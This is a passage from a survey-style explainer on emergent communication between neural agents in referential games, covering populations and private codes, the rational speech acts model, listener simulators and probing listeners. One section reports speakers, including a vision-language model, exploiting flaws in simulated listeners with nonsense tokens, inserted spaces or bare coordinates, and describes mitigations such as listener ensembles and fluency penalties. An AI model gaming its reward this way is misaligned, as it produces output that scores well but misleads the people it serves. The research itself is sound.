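Lee and colleagues also put an English, a German and a French agent in one community, where each learned the other two languages. Only the community with more data translated clearly better than separate pairs, although they report the advantage for communities in general. Averaged over the six translation directions, BLEU was 4.8 for separate pairs, 4.9 for a community with the same number of training examples, and 6.5 for a community whose speakers had twice as many captions. The community with equal data did learn faster, needing less practice with each pair of languages.

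Machine translation has since developed mostly from text. The better programs already used attention in 2017, which lets a translator look back at individual words of the original sentence. Lee and colleagues left it out because it would have given one agent access to the other's internal states. Attention is now standard, and general-purpose language models translate well between widely used languages without pictures or games.

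Vision-language models could play the same game today without training in each other's languages, but a search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test in which the speaker used one human language and the listener another. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, the models use invented languages, and the listener's prompt describes the language as one the listener invented earlier. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) bases its game on 42 English dialogues in which people identified abstract shapes. A test across languages would probably be most informative for languages the models handle poorly, or for words with no exact equivalent.

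### Why pairs end up with private codes

Agents that invent their own codes have no dictionary or human captions to give them a common language. As in Lewis's game, two pairs that learn separately will usually settle on different codes, and even the two members of a pair may use different codes.

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, had agents take turns sending and receiving. Each agent saw half of a picture of a coloured shape, and after exchanging messages, both had to pick the right caption out of ten. Two agents that had trained together did well, but when each played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The pair had developed a different code for each direction of communication. In communities of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with other members.

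In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in a game without images. The speaker sees a red or green light, and the listener, in another room, must open or close a switch. Neither knows which action goes with which colour, and they learn only whether they succeeded. Suppose the right response to red is to open the switch. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and B responds by opening the switch. When they swap roles, B sends "ba" for green, and A responds by closing the switch. They succeed every time, although A would close the switch if it heard its own message for red, which would be the wrong action.

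In about 40% of 1,000 runs, two agents always interpreted the signals in the same way, and in another 40% they never did. They earned the full reward in both cases. The difference mattered once a third agent joined. If "ba" meant red when A said it and green when B said it, the newcomer had no single response that worked for both. Groups that had started with matching interpretations recovered, but many of the others didn't, and after 10,000 more rounds the average reward was 80% of the maximum. When three agents played together from the start, their interpretations matched 98% of the time, but the mismatches returned if two of the three weren't allowed to play with each other.

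Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared meanings require at least three agents that all interact, and suggest using a group of three to detect hidden misunderstandings. This is a good test for a game with two lights and few signals, but it may not be enough when agents have many messages, because a listener could then learn a separate code for each partner.

### When communities meet

Graesser and colleagues also trained two communities of ten agents separately, then let some agents play with members of the other community. These agents were the first to learn to communicate with the other community, but the rest learned soon after. When play between communities was twice as common as play within them, agents that had never played together succeeded 65.6% of the time after 200,000 plays. When it was half as common, they succeeded 52.4% of the time.

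When 10% of the possible links between the communities were in place, agents from different communities succeeded 42.1% of the time. Success rose to 65.6% with 20% of the links and hardly changed with more.

If one community was clearly larger, its code took over. The researchers checked this by pairing agents from after the contact with saved copies of agents from before it. Copies from the majority communicated almost perfectly with the later agents, while copies from the minority did little better than chance. When the two communities were nearly equal in size, they ended up with a mixed code that copies from both partly understood.

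Graesser and colleagues compare the mixture to a creole, a new language that grows out of contact between others, and find that it is simpler than either original code. They measure complexity by how unpredictable an agent's messages are, so a simpler code has fewer ways of saying the same thing. Linguists mean something somewhat different when they say that creoles have simpler grammar.

In a chain of five communities, agents from neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as agents from the same community did, but agents from opposite ends performed close to chance. This resembles a chain of dialects, in which people can talk to those in the next village but not to those far away. Making the middle community larger brought its neighbours' codes closer together but worsened communication between the most distant communities. When all five communities were in contact, the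 chain effect disappeared.

An agent that moves between communities can also keep their codes separate. Verma (2020), in *Emergence of Multilingualism in Population based Referential Games*, ran a small experiment with five kinds of image and five symbols, in which a speaker travelled between two or three communities and learned to use a different code in each. This was fairly easy because the speaker received a label identifying its listener's community. By contrast, Pitzer and Mihai's speaker got worse at communicating with its old listener as it adapted to a new one.

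### Rotating partners and varying the population

One might expect playing with many partners to improve a code, since a private convention is less useful in a large group. This seems to hold for people. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, cite an experiment by Raviv and colleagues with 150 people, in which larger groups invented simpler and more consistent languages.

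Rita and colleagues found no such benefit among neural networks. Their speakers described objects that each had four attributes, and the listeners had to reconstruct the objects. As the population grew, the speakers' codes became no more alike and no more compositional, and the agents got no better at handling new objects. The researchers suspected that the agents were too similar, so they made them learn at different speeds by updating some after fewer games than others.

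With two speakers and two listeners, the code was much better when the speakers learned faster than the listeners. A very fast listener can quickly learn almost any code, so the speaker gains little by improving it. A slow listener forces the speaker to find messages the listener can already interpret. Two fast speakers with the same slow listeners also tend to find the same messages.

When learning speeds varied at random, larger populations did develop better codes. Average topographic similarity was 22% higher in populations of 20 than in populations of 2, and the speakers' codes were much more alike. Accuracy on new objects stayed about the same. But even the largest mixed population didn't beat the best small group with fast speakers and slow listeners. Rita and colleagues suggest that larger populations improve because they are more likely to include some very slow listeners. If so,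 designers could get the same benefit in a small group by slowing the listeners down.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain why rotating partners may do so little. Suppose a listener plays with several speakers, and let $\bar\pi(m\mid x)$ be the average probability that they send message *m* for image *x*. If every image is a candidate, the best possible listener gives image *x* the probability

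$$\rho^*(x\mid m)=\frac{\bar\pi(m\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y \bar\pi(m\mid y)\,p(y)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is how often *x* is the target. In other words, it learns how its speakers use each message, taken together. If one speaker says "a" for a giraffe and another says "c", the listener can learn both words. There is a problem only if two speakers use the same message for different images, and agents with ten-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 20 have about 10<sup>13</sup> messages to choose from. Rotation therefore gives speakers little reason to agree. This may be why Chaabouni and colleagues' larger populations had no advantage on new photographs.

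Michel and colleagues tried a different kind of training, called partitioning. They treated each speaker and listener as one agent, and trained the listener only on messages from its own speaker. The speaker still earned rewards when other agents' listeners understood its messages. Since those listeners no longer adapted to it, the speaker had to move towards the codes they had already learned.

To test this, they arranged 20 agents in a ring, where each trained only with itself and its two neighbours. These are the accuracies in games with photographs and with objects made of four attributes:

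| Partner | Photographs, ordinary training | Photographs, partitioned | Objects, ordinary training | Objects, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on photographs dropped almost to zero for agents just two places apart, much as it did between distant communities in the chain. With partitioning, accuracy was still about 95% between agents on opposite sides of the ring. Partitioning worked less well for attribute objects, which shows that it doesn't guarantee a common code, even when familiar partners understand each other almost perfectly.

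Partitioning also made population size matter. In ordinary populations, where every agent could play with every other, topographic similarity was about the same with 3 agents as with 20. In partitioned populations, it was about ten points higher with 20 agents than with 5, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Letting listeners train with other agents' speakers even a tenth of the time reduced topographic similarity.

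### Preparing for human partners

A person who joins a game already speaks a language and won't spend thousands of rounds learning a new one. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou tried to prepare agents for such partners by combining a growing population of agents with a limited number of human captions (*Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, 2021). They worried that agents in a fixed population would gradually become alike, leaving little variety to learn from.

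To train a listener, the program first teaches a speaker from 5,000 captioned photographs and stores a copy of it. It then repeats three steps:

1. A "meta-listener" practises with all the stored speakers.
2. The newest speaker plays with the meta-listener and changes its messages to earn more reward.
3. That speaker trains on the human captions again, to limit language drift, and the program adds the result to the store.

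The program trains a meta-speaker in the same way, with a growing store of listeners. Finally, both meta-agents train on the human captions.

The first step uses meta-learning, which aims for parameters that can adapt quickly. If $J_S$ is the meta-listener's loss when it plays with speaker *S*, the program looks for parameters φ that minimise

$$\sum_S J_S\big(\varphi-\alpha\nabla J_S(\varphi)\big)$$

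The expression in brackets is the listener's parameters after one small update, of size α, for speaker *S*. So the listener's score depends on how well it plays after adjusting slightly to each partner, and the test uses different images from the adjustment.

Gupta and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times and found that accuracy barely fell when they paired speakers and listeners from different runs. Agents that had learned from a fixed population did noticeably worse with unfamiliar partners, even though they too had trained on human captions.

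The meta-speaker's descriptions of photographs were also closer to human ones, with a BLEU score of 29.3, compared with 24.2 for a speaker trained only on captions. In another version of the game, the speaker read an English sentence and described it in German, and the listener had to find the original among 15 English sentences. The meta-speaker scored 25.2, compared with 20.8 for a speaker trained only on translations. But the speaker trained only on translations reached 24.6 when it drew each word at random from the 40 most likely instead of always taking the most likely one, so most of the gain was possible without the game.

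The researchers then had 45 students play with the agents. The meta-agents did better with people, as speakers and as listeners, than agents trained by the other methods, though not as well as two people playing together. No student played consecutive games with the same agent, so students had little chance to learn an agent's habits. Accuracy between agents would not have predicted these results well. In a version with only 2,000 captioned photographs, agents that had learned no English did best with each other, but their messages had a BLEU score of about zero.

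The tests with human speakers were easier than real conversation would be. Gupta and colleagues discarded descriptions that other people didn't interpret consistently and those that differed too much from the existing caption for the same photograph. The remaining descriptions were clear and resembled the agents' training captions, so the results don't show how well the listener would understand people who describe things in their own way.

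## Choosing words by simulating the listener

Gupta and colleagues trained their speaker with many partners so that it could communicate with unfamiliar listeners. A speaker can also adapt its words to a particular listener if it has a model of how that listener will respond. It considers several messages, predicts which image the listener would choose after each, and sends the one most likely to lead the listener to the target image.

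### The rational speech acts model

The usual mathematical account of this reasoning is the rational speech acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). *TRACE* (2026) calls it the dominant computational approach to how speakers refer to things in context.

The model starts from a literal listener, which follows the 1/*m* rule and guesses among the objects that fit the message. If message *u* is true of |*u*| of the candidates, the literal listener chooses object *o* with probability

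$$L_0(o\mid u)=\begin{cases}1/|u| & \text{if } u \text{ is true of } o\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The speaker imagines this listener and prefers messages that would lead it to the target:

$$S_1(u\mid o)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o\mid u)-\text{cost}(u)]\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o\mid u')-\text{cost}(u')]\big)}$$

The cost can represent the effort of saying something long or unusual. α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best message. Suppose the literal listener would pick the target with probability 1 after hearing one message and 1/2 after hearing another, and both messages have the same cost. The speaker sends the better message two-thirds of the time at α = 1 and 94% of the time at α = 4.

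A more sophisticated listener can reason about this speaker in turn:

$$L_1(o\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid o)\,P(o)$$

Here *P*(*o*) is the probability, before the speaker says anything, that object *o* is the target. It is higher for objects that stand out. This listener hears "blue" and chooses the blue square over the blue circle.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, who each saw three objects and divided a bet of 100 among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object, and another on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". To estimate *P*(*o*), a third group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some predictions were easy, since hardly anyone bets on a red object after hearing "blue". Without the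 predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

### A red cup and a colour-blind listener

The model becomes more useful when listeners differ. Suppose the target is a red cup with a handle, and the distractors are a blue cup with a handle and a blue cup without one. The speaker may be talking to an ordinary listener or to a colour-blind one that can't tell the red cup from the blue ones. Both take words literally, and these are their chances of choosing the target:

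| Message | Ordinary listener | Colour-blind listener |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Handle" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Red, handle" | 1 | 1/2 |

If the speaker can say only one word and knows which listener it has, the choice is easy. If it doesn't know, it can average over the two. Let *c* be the probability that the listener is colour-blind. "Red" then succeeds with probability

$$(1-c)\times 1+c\times\tfrac13=1-\tfrac23c$$

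and "handle" with probability 1/2. The two are equal when *c* = 3/4, so the speaker should switch to "handle" only when it is more than 75% sure that the listener is colour-blind. "Red" remains the better bet for so long because it gains a lot with an ordinary listener (1 against 1/2) and loses little with a colour-blind one (1/3 against 1/2).

That threshold applies to a speaker that maximises the number of rounds it expects to win. The rational speech acts speaker uses the logarithm of the probability, which penalises low probabilities more heavily. If it averages the logarithms for the two listeners, it switches once *c* log 3 exceeds log 2, which happens when *c* is above about 63%.

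A speaker that can use two words should say both, unless the extra word is penalized. If the penalty is equivalent to losing 5% of rounds, "red, handle" is the best message when *c* is between 30% and 90%. *The division of labor in communication* uses the same kind of averaging for a speaker who can't see everything the listener sees, and it predicts the extra detail people gave in the experiment with stars.

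All this assumes literal listeners. Suppose instead that an ordinary listener reasons about the speaker, the available words are "red", "blue" and "handle", and α is 1. A speaker would say "handle" a third of the time when it meant the red cup and half the time when it meant the blue cup with a handle. A listener who hears "handle" therefore gives the red cup a 40% probability and that blue cup 60%. So a speaker that avoids colour words out of caution can mislead a listener that doesn't know why it avoids them.

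### From three words to whole sentences

English has too many possible sentences for a speaker to compare them all, and nobody can list which ones are true of a picture. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, handled both problems with neural networks trained on ordinary captions. One network, the literal speaker, generates captions for a picture without access to the distractor. The other, the literal listener, estimates which of two pictures a caption describes. The program draws 100 captions from the speaker, scores each with the listener, and sends the one that gives the target the highest probability.

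For example, one clip-art scene showed an owl in a tree, wearing a hat. A caption about the hat would have been true, but only a caption that mentioned the tree distinguished the scene from the distractor. People playing the listener chose the right picture 81% of the time with captions chosen by this method and 64% of the time with ordinary captions. When the two scenes differed by a single object, the figures were 68% and 53%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

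Most of the benefit came from comparing many captions. In preliminary tests, success was 66% with one caption to choose from, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Andreas and Klein also trained a network to imitate the chosen captions, which would have avoided the need to compare them, but it reached only 69%.

### Listeners that know less

The listener network in that experiment had learned from the same kind of captions as the speaker, so the two had similar knowledge. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (Takmaz et al., 2023) studied a speaker that knew much more than its listener. The speaker had learned from people's descriptions of photographs in five domains (appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles), while each listener had learned from only one. Given human descriptions, listeners picked the right photograph out of six 83% of the time in their own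 domain but only 19% of the time in the others, close to the 17% expected from guessing.

For each type of listener, the researchers trained a simulator, a network that predicts which photograph the listener will choose. The speaker turns the photographs into a list of numbers and generates a sentence from that list. If the simulator predicts a wrong choice, the program works backwards from the error to adjust the list slightly, and the speaker generates a new sentence. This repeats until the simulator predicts the right choice or the program reaches a maximum number of attempts. The speaker's parameters never change, so it keeps everything it learned in training and can use a different simulator for its next listener.

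| Simulator | Accuracy in the listener's domain | Accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Of a listener that knows all five domains | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Of the listener's own type | 71.8% | 26.7% |

The general simulator helped the speaker find descriptions that fit the target better than the distractors. This was enough when the listener knew the domain, but it was no use when the listener didn't know the words. In that case, only a simulator of the listener's type helped, and the listener was still wrong almost three times out of four. The program also gave the speaker the listener's type, so the speaker didn't have to infer it from the listener's guesses.

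The speaker adapted some descriptions ingeniously, calling a pink food truck "pink donuts" for a listener that knew only food. Other descriptions were barely English, such as "must bookshelves in the salad?" for a picture of a salad when the listener knew only indoor scenes. Takmaz and colleagues acknowledge that people might not understand such sentences even when an artificial listener does.

### Learning a model of the listener during the game

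Takmaz and colleagues trained their simulators beforehand. The speaker in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023) builds its model of the listener while still learning to speak. The speaker has a vocabulary of 200 words and is meant to resemble a child, while the listener acts as a fluent teacher.

The listener declines to choose an image if its highest probability for any candidate is below a threshold. If it is moderately confident, it chooses and also gives the speaker a human caption of the target to learn from. If it is very confident, it just chooses. The speaker gets 1 point for a correct choice, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses a smaller amount if the listener declines, so misleading messages are penalised more than incomprehensible ones. When the listener chooses with a probability *p* of being right, the speaker's average reward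 is 2*p* − 1, so the speaker loses less if the listener declines when *p* is well below one half.

The speaker generates several candidate sentences and scores each by multiplying two probabilities: how likely the speaker was to produce the sentence, and how likely its model of the listener is to choose the target. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the second probability. They also tried the real listener in place of the model. The columns show which distractors the speaker had trained with:

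| Basis for choosing a sentence | Random distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No listener model in the speaker | 81% | 81% |
| Speaker's probability only | 85% | 83% |
| Both probabilities equally | 88% | 85% |
| Almost entirely the listener model | 88% | 88% |
| Almost entirely the real listener | 89% | 87% |

With human captions, the listener scored 92%. The learned model worked nearly as well as the real listener, so a speaker can apparently get most of the benefit by watching what its listener chooses. But some of the improvement had nothing to do with the listener, since speakers that gave their listener model no weight still did two to four points better than speakers without one.

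This speaker learned about a single listener over a long training period. In *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021) gave their speaker only 20 games with each new partner. They created 120 listeners, each with a vocabulary of 5,000 words divided unevenly among ten languages. One might have a lot of German, some Greek and almost no Chinese. In every game, the speaker produced 50 descriptions of the target, five in each language, and had to choose the one its partner was most likely to understand. The listener then picked from ten similar photographs.

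The speaker's model of the listener is a copy of the listener's type of network. After each game, the program gives the model the partner's choices so far and updates it by five small steps, so that it predicts those choices better. Meta-learning on 80 training listeners had found starting parameters from which a few such steps go a long way. In tests with listeners it had never met, the speaker had these success rates:

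| How the speaker chose its description | Success |
|---|---|
| The most probable description, with no listener model | 37.4% |
| With a fixed model, the listener it had trained with | 42.8% |
| With a model that adapts to the partner | 58.2% |
| With the partner's own network as the model | 91.2% |

The second row is the rational speech acts approach as researchers usually apply it with neural networks, where the speaker always reasons about the same listener. Adapting to the partner helped much more than reasoning about the wrong listener. The last row shows that the speaker nearly always had a description its partner would have understood, but didn't know the partner well enough to choose it. The adaptive speaker's average includes the first few games, when it had little information about its partner, and its predictions improved over each session.

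Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on household tasks, where the speaker could give either a general instruction, such as "cool the wine bottle", or a series of small steps. With no penalty for length, the speaker mostly spelled out every step. With a very high penalty, it mostly gave general instructions, which many listeners couldn't follow, so it did not do significantly better than a speaker that chose at random.

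### When the speaker fools its own simulator

A simulated listener makes mistakes, and a speaker that searches for messages the simulator approves of will tend to find them. Takmaz and colleagues' simulators predicted the choices of listeners outside their domain correctly 73% of the time, yet the speaker succeeded in only 27% of those rounds. Part of the reason may be that the program keeps rewriting a sentence until the simulator predicts success, which favours sentences that the simulator is wrong about. (The researchers suspect that the descriptions also became too abstract.)

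Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners!*, showed how badly this can go. They trained a listener on true descriptions of coloured shapes, froze it, and trained a speaker to make it choose the target from three pictures. In one version, the speaker and listener had only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur in such descriptions. In the other, they had the roughly 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2. The researchers then tested the speaker in new games, both with its training listener and with a listener that had learned separately from the same kind of descriptions:

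| Vocabulary | Training listener | New listener | Share of tokens from the shape vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would give 33%. With the large vocabulary, the speaker had learned nonsense that only its training listener responded to. This is language drift, but the listener never changed, so the two agents can't have developed a private code together. Instead, the speaker had discovered the listener's quirks. Testing with new pictures but the same listener would have missed the problem.

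Wang and colleagues traced the failure to poor calibration. A well-calibrated listener's confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be unsure about a string of words unlike anything in its training. Theirs was almost as confident about nonsense as about "red circle". Their remedy was to train the speaker with an ensemble, a group of *n* listeners whose probabilities the program averages:

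$$L(t\mid u)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L^j(t\mid u)$$

Suppose a single listener gives the target a probability of 98% on hearing a nonsense message and 95% on hearing "red circle". The speaker's loss, −log *L*, is 0.02 for the nonsense and 0.05 for the good description, so training favours the nonsense. Now add two listeners that learned from different examples. All three give the target 95% on hearing "red circle", so its loss stays at 0.05. But each links the nonsense just as strongly to a different picture. If the two new listeners give the target 1% each on hearing it, the average probability is 33% and the loss for the nonsense rises to 1.10.

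As the ensemble grew to 30 listeners, the speaker's accuracy with new listeners caught up with its accuracy with the ensemble, and the share of tokens from the shape vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener's network to imitate an ensemble takes less compute, but it didn't help, and that listener remained overconfident.

The ensemble can expose an error only if its members disagree about it. All of Wang and colleagues' listeners, including the new ones in the tests, had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, so they may well have shared some errors. Half of the speaker's tokens still didn't belong in a description of shapes, and the researchers didn't test whether people understood its messages.

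Andreas and Klein had anticipated the problem in 2016 and suggested another safeguard. Their program can score a description *d* by

$$p_{\text{speaker}}(d\mid \text{target})^{\lambda}\times p_{\text{listener}}(\text{target}\mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

so that a description loses points if an ordinary caption writer would be unlikely to produce it. A weight of λ = 0.02 was enough to make the descriptions as fluent as ordinary captions, at 4.8 out of 5 in people's ratings, with little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues' speakers did well with almost no such weight. That isn't as surprising as it looks, because they chose among sentences that the speaker had already produced as plausible English. Wang and colleagues' training could push the speaker towards any string of tokens at all, which gave it far more opportunities to exploit the listener.

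### Following a listener's gaze

Another way to make the simulator harder to fool is to make it behave more like a person. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) used about 17,000 recordings of eye movements to train a listener to predict where people look as they hear a description. The listener produces a point in the image for each word, and in tests its last point fell on the target 84% of the time. The speaker was Molmo, a pretrained vision-language model, which had to describe an object marked by a box. They trained it with REINFORCE and tried several rewards based on the predicted gaze.

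One version rewards the whole description if the gaze reaches the target at any point. Another rewards each word according to how far it moves the gaze towards the target:

$$r_t=\frac{d(g_{t-1})-d(g_t)}{d(g_0)}$$

Here *d*(*g<sub>t</sub>*) is the distance from the gaze to the target after word *t*. Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels away. If "pink" reduces the distance to 40 pixels, that word earns 0.6. If "shirt" then brings the gaze onto the target, that word earns 0.4. Further words earn nothing, so the speaker has no reason to add them.

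Wright and Suhr then had people listen to the descriptions and click on the object they thought the speaker meant:

| Speaker | Success | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before this training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Reward for each move towards the target | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Reward if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Reward for success only, without gaze | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
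| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

One reward cut descriptions from 15.4 to 4.0 words, and another raised success from 75.2% to 80.0%, but neither reward did both. The speaker in the fourth row trained with an ordinary copy of Molmo that reads the whole description and points at an object. It was the most successful of the trained speakers, but its descriptions were the longest in the table. People were briefer and more accurate than any of them.

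The speakers found weaknesses in their simulated listeners here too. When Wright and Suhr combined the word-by-word reward with the pointing listener, the speaker began to insert extra spaces in more than half of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of words. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. The speaker did better than untrained Molmo with a different machine listener (52% against 46%), but slightly worse with people (74% against 75%). Another speaker occasionally gave only coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but a person can't.

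The gaze listener could also be exploited. A third gaze reward stopped counting words once the gaze first touched the target, but the gaze then stayed there only 37% of the time. In the machine tests, the speaker trained with this reward came closest to human descriptions on a combined measure of accuracy and length, but people understood it less often than untrained Molmo. To limit such exploits, Wright and Suhr penalised all their speakers for straying too far from the original model's choice of words, much as Andreas and Klein had done with λ. When they removed the penalty from this speaker, its training reward rose, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and its test results got worse.

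Gaze may not be the best way to get short descriptions. When Wright and Suhr added a penalty for length to the reward for success, descriptions fell from 19.7 to 9.5 words in tests with the machine listener, and accuracy hardly changed (61.9% to 61.1%). None of the gaze-trained speakers scored above 54.3% in those tests. Molmo reached 60.3% with 3.3 words per description after training on about 90 descriptions written by people. Wright and Suhr didn't test either of these speakers with human listeners, and their results show that success with a machine listener can be a poor predictor of what people understand. But when they repeated the gaze training on two other vision-language models, the improvements were inconsistent, which they attribute to settings they had tuned for Molmo.

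## Learning from trial and error what a listener understands

A speaker that meets a new listener may not know what the listener understands. It can find out by trying a word, seeing which image the listener picks, and using the result to choose the next word.

### Updating a belief about one listener

Take the three cups again, where "red" is the best word for an ordinary listener and "handle" is the safer one for a colour-blind listener. The speaker can say one word per round, and it starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its listener is colour-blind. If ordinary listeners never made mistakes, a single failure with "red" would settle the matter. Suppose instead that they miss "red" 5% of the time. A colour-blind listener guesses among the three cups, so it misses "red" two-thirds of the time. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

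$$P(\text{colour-blind}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{0.2\times\frac23}{0.2\times\frac23+0.8\times0.05}\approx0.77$$

The occasional mistakes also change when the speaker should switch words. If *c* is the chance that the listener is colour-blind, "red" now succeeds with probability 0.95(1 − *c*) + *c*/3. This falls below one half, the success rate of "handle", when *c* is above about 73%, compared with 75% when ordinary listeners never made mistakes. One failure is therefore just enough to make the speaker switch.

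The table shows how the belief changes over a few rounds with new cups of the same kind, if the listener's mistakes in different rounds are independent:

| Results with "red" so far | Chance that the listener is colour-blind | Chance that "red" succeeds next | Better word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 83% | "Red" |
| One success | 8% | 90% | "Red" |
| One failure | 77% | 48% | "Handle" |
| One success and one failure | 54% | 62% | "Red" |
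| Two failures | 98% | 35% | "Handle" |

A speaker that always says the word it expects to work better can get stuck. "Handle" works half the time with both kinds of listener, so the speaker can't learn from the result which kind it has. After one failure, the speaker would say "handle" from then on, and its belief would stay at 77%. If the listener is ordinary, the speaker would succeed in half of the remaining rounds when it could have succeeded in 95%.

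Saying "red" once more would reduce the speaker's chance of success in that round from 50% to 48%. But it would raise its average chance in the next round from 50% to 56%, because the speaker would have a better idea of which word to use. The gain outweighs the loss even if only one more round follows. Choosing a message partly to learn from the listener's response is called probing.

### Listeners with gaps in their understanding

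Corona and colleagues trained a speaker to learn by trial and error what its listener understands, using listeners that differ in their understanding of many attributes. In each game, both agents see two photographs. The speaker names one attribute of the target, such as "black wing", and the listener picks a photograph. The speaker gets 1 point if the listener is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so guessing earns 0 on average.

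A pretrained vision network gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for every attribute. Each listener has two numbers of its own for each attribute *a*: a threshold $\delta_a$ and a reliability $p_a$. It subtracts the distractor's score from the target's to get a difference *z*. (It doesn't know which photograph is the target, but its rule depends only on the size of the difference and on which photograph scores higher.) If the difference is smaller than the threshold, the listener picks at random. Otherwise it picks the photograph with the higher score with probability $p_a$, and picks at random the rest of the time. Its chance of finding the target works out as

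$$P(\text{correct})=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{if } |z|<\delta_a\\[2pt] \tfrac12(1+p_a) & \text{if } z\ge\delta_a\\[2pt] \tfrac12(1-p_a) & \text{if } z\le-\delta_a\end{cases}$$

The last case applies when the attribute shows more strongly in the distractor, which makes it a bad choice of word.

Suppose one listener has a threshold of 0.1 and a reliability of 1 for "red", and another has a threshold of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6. If the target scores 0.9 for redness and the distractor 0.6, the first listener is always right and the second guesses. If the distractor scores only 0.1, the first is still always right, and the second is right 80% of the time. So success with an easy pair doesn't prove the listener understands "red" well.

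The researchers used only two levels of understanding. An attribute that a listener understands has a low threshold and a reliability of 1, while one that it doesn't understand has a high threshold and a reliability below 1.

The population consisted of 25 clusters of 100 listeners. Each cluster had its own probability of understanding each attribute, so its members had similar but not identical gaps in understanding. The speaker could therefore learn that certain gaps tend to occur together. The test listeners were new to the speaker but came from the same 25 clusters as the training listeners, so the experiment doesn't show how the speaker would manage with a listener whose gaps followed an unfamiliar pattern.

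### Practice games and memory

A session with a listener starts with practice games, in which the speaker can explore, and ends with evaluation games, which measure what it has learned. The speaker doesn't start out knowing which cluster the listener belongs to. Rita and colleagues point out that agents in ordinary population training don't know who their partner is either, but Corona and colleagues' speaker has a memory that lets it work out the listener's cluster.

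The memory is a recurrent network that keeps a list of numbers and updates it after every game, using only the attribute the speaker named and whether the listener was right. A second network combines the memory with the differences between the two photographs and predicts the reward for naming each attribute. In the evaluation games, the speaker always names the attribute with the highest predicted reward. A person can also read these predictions to see which attributes the speaker expects the listener to understand.

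The memory does not record how different the photographs were. Confusing two similar reds therefore leaves the same record as confusing a fire truck with water, even though the second mistake is much stronger evidence of a gap in the listener's understanding.

Corona and colleagues compared three policies for choosing attributes in the practice games:

- Random sampling names any attribute at random.
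- The epsilon-greedy policy names the attribute with the highest predicted reward, except that with probability ε it names a random one.
- The active policy uses a separate network, which learns by trial and error which attributes to try.

The active policy has an unusual reward:

$$R=-\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}(V_k-r_k)^2$$

Here *M* is the number of evaluation games, $V_k$ is the reward the speaker predicted in evaluation game *k*, and $r_k$ is the reward it got. The policy does well if the practice games help the speaker predict its later rewards accurately, so it is not penalized for losing a practice game if the loss is informative.

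### What the speaker learned

Corona and colleagues tested the speaker on photographs of animals, birds and scenes. With the epsilon-greedy and active policies, the speaker identified the attributes its listener misunderstood within 20 practice games, at least five times faster than with random sampling. Random sampling should catch up once it covers every attribute.

Part of the reason is probably that random sampling wastes many games. If a randomly chosen attribute is about equally strong in both photographs, even a listener that understands it perfectly has to guess, so the result is as uninformative as saying "handle" in the cup example. The epsilon-greedy policy mostly names attributes that distinguish the photographs, which are also the ones that will be useful to the speaker later.

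The active policy played no better than the epsilon-greedy one, so its special reward seems to have been unnecessary. Two of the paper's reviewers wanted a comparison with a policy rewarded simply for winning practice games (NeurIPS, 2019), which would have shown whether learning to probe for its own sake has any benefit. The epsilon-greedy policy's success suggests that a little randomness may be enough, at least in this game.

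To check that the memory mattered, the researchers trained speakers whose memory was always a list of zeros. The speakers with a working memory did better on all three sets of photographs, and they improved as they played more games with the same listener. The paper also compares them with a "reactive" speaker that sticks to one randomly chosen attribute until it fails and then switches to another. This comparison is weaker evidence that memory matters, because the reactive speaker doesn't look at the photographs and so would do badly even with a listener that understood everything.

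The memory also reflected the clusters. Corona and colleagues collected the contents of the memory from about 50,000 sessions, had a program sort them into 25 groups by similarity, and compared these groups with the listeners' real clusters. Their measure was the variation of information,

$$VI(C,C')=H(C)+H(C')-2I(C,C')$$

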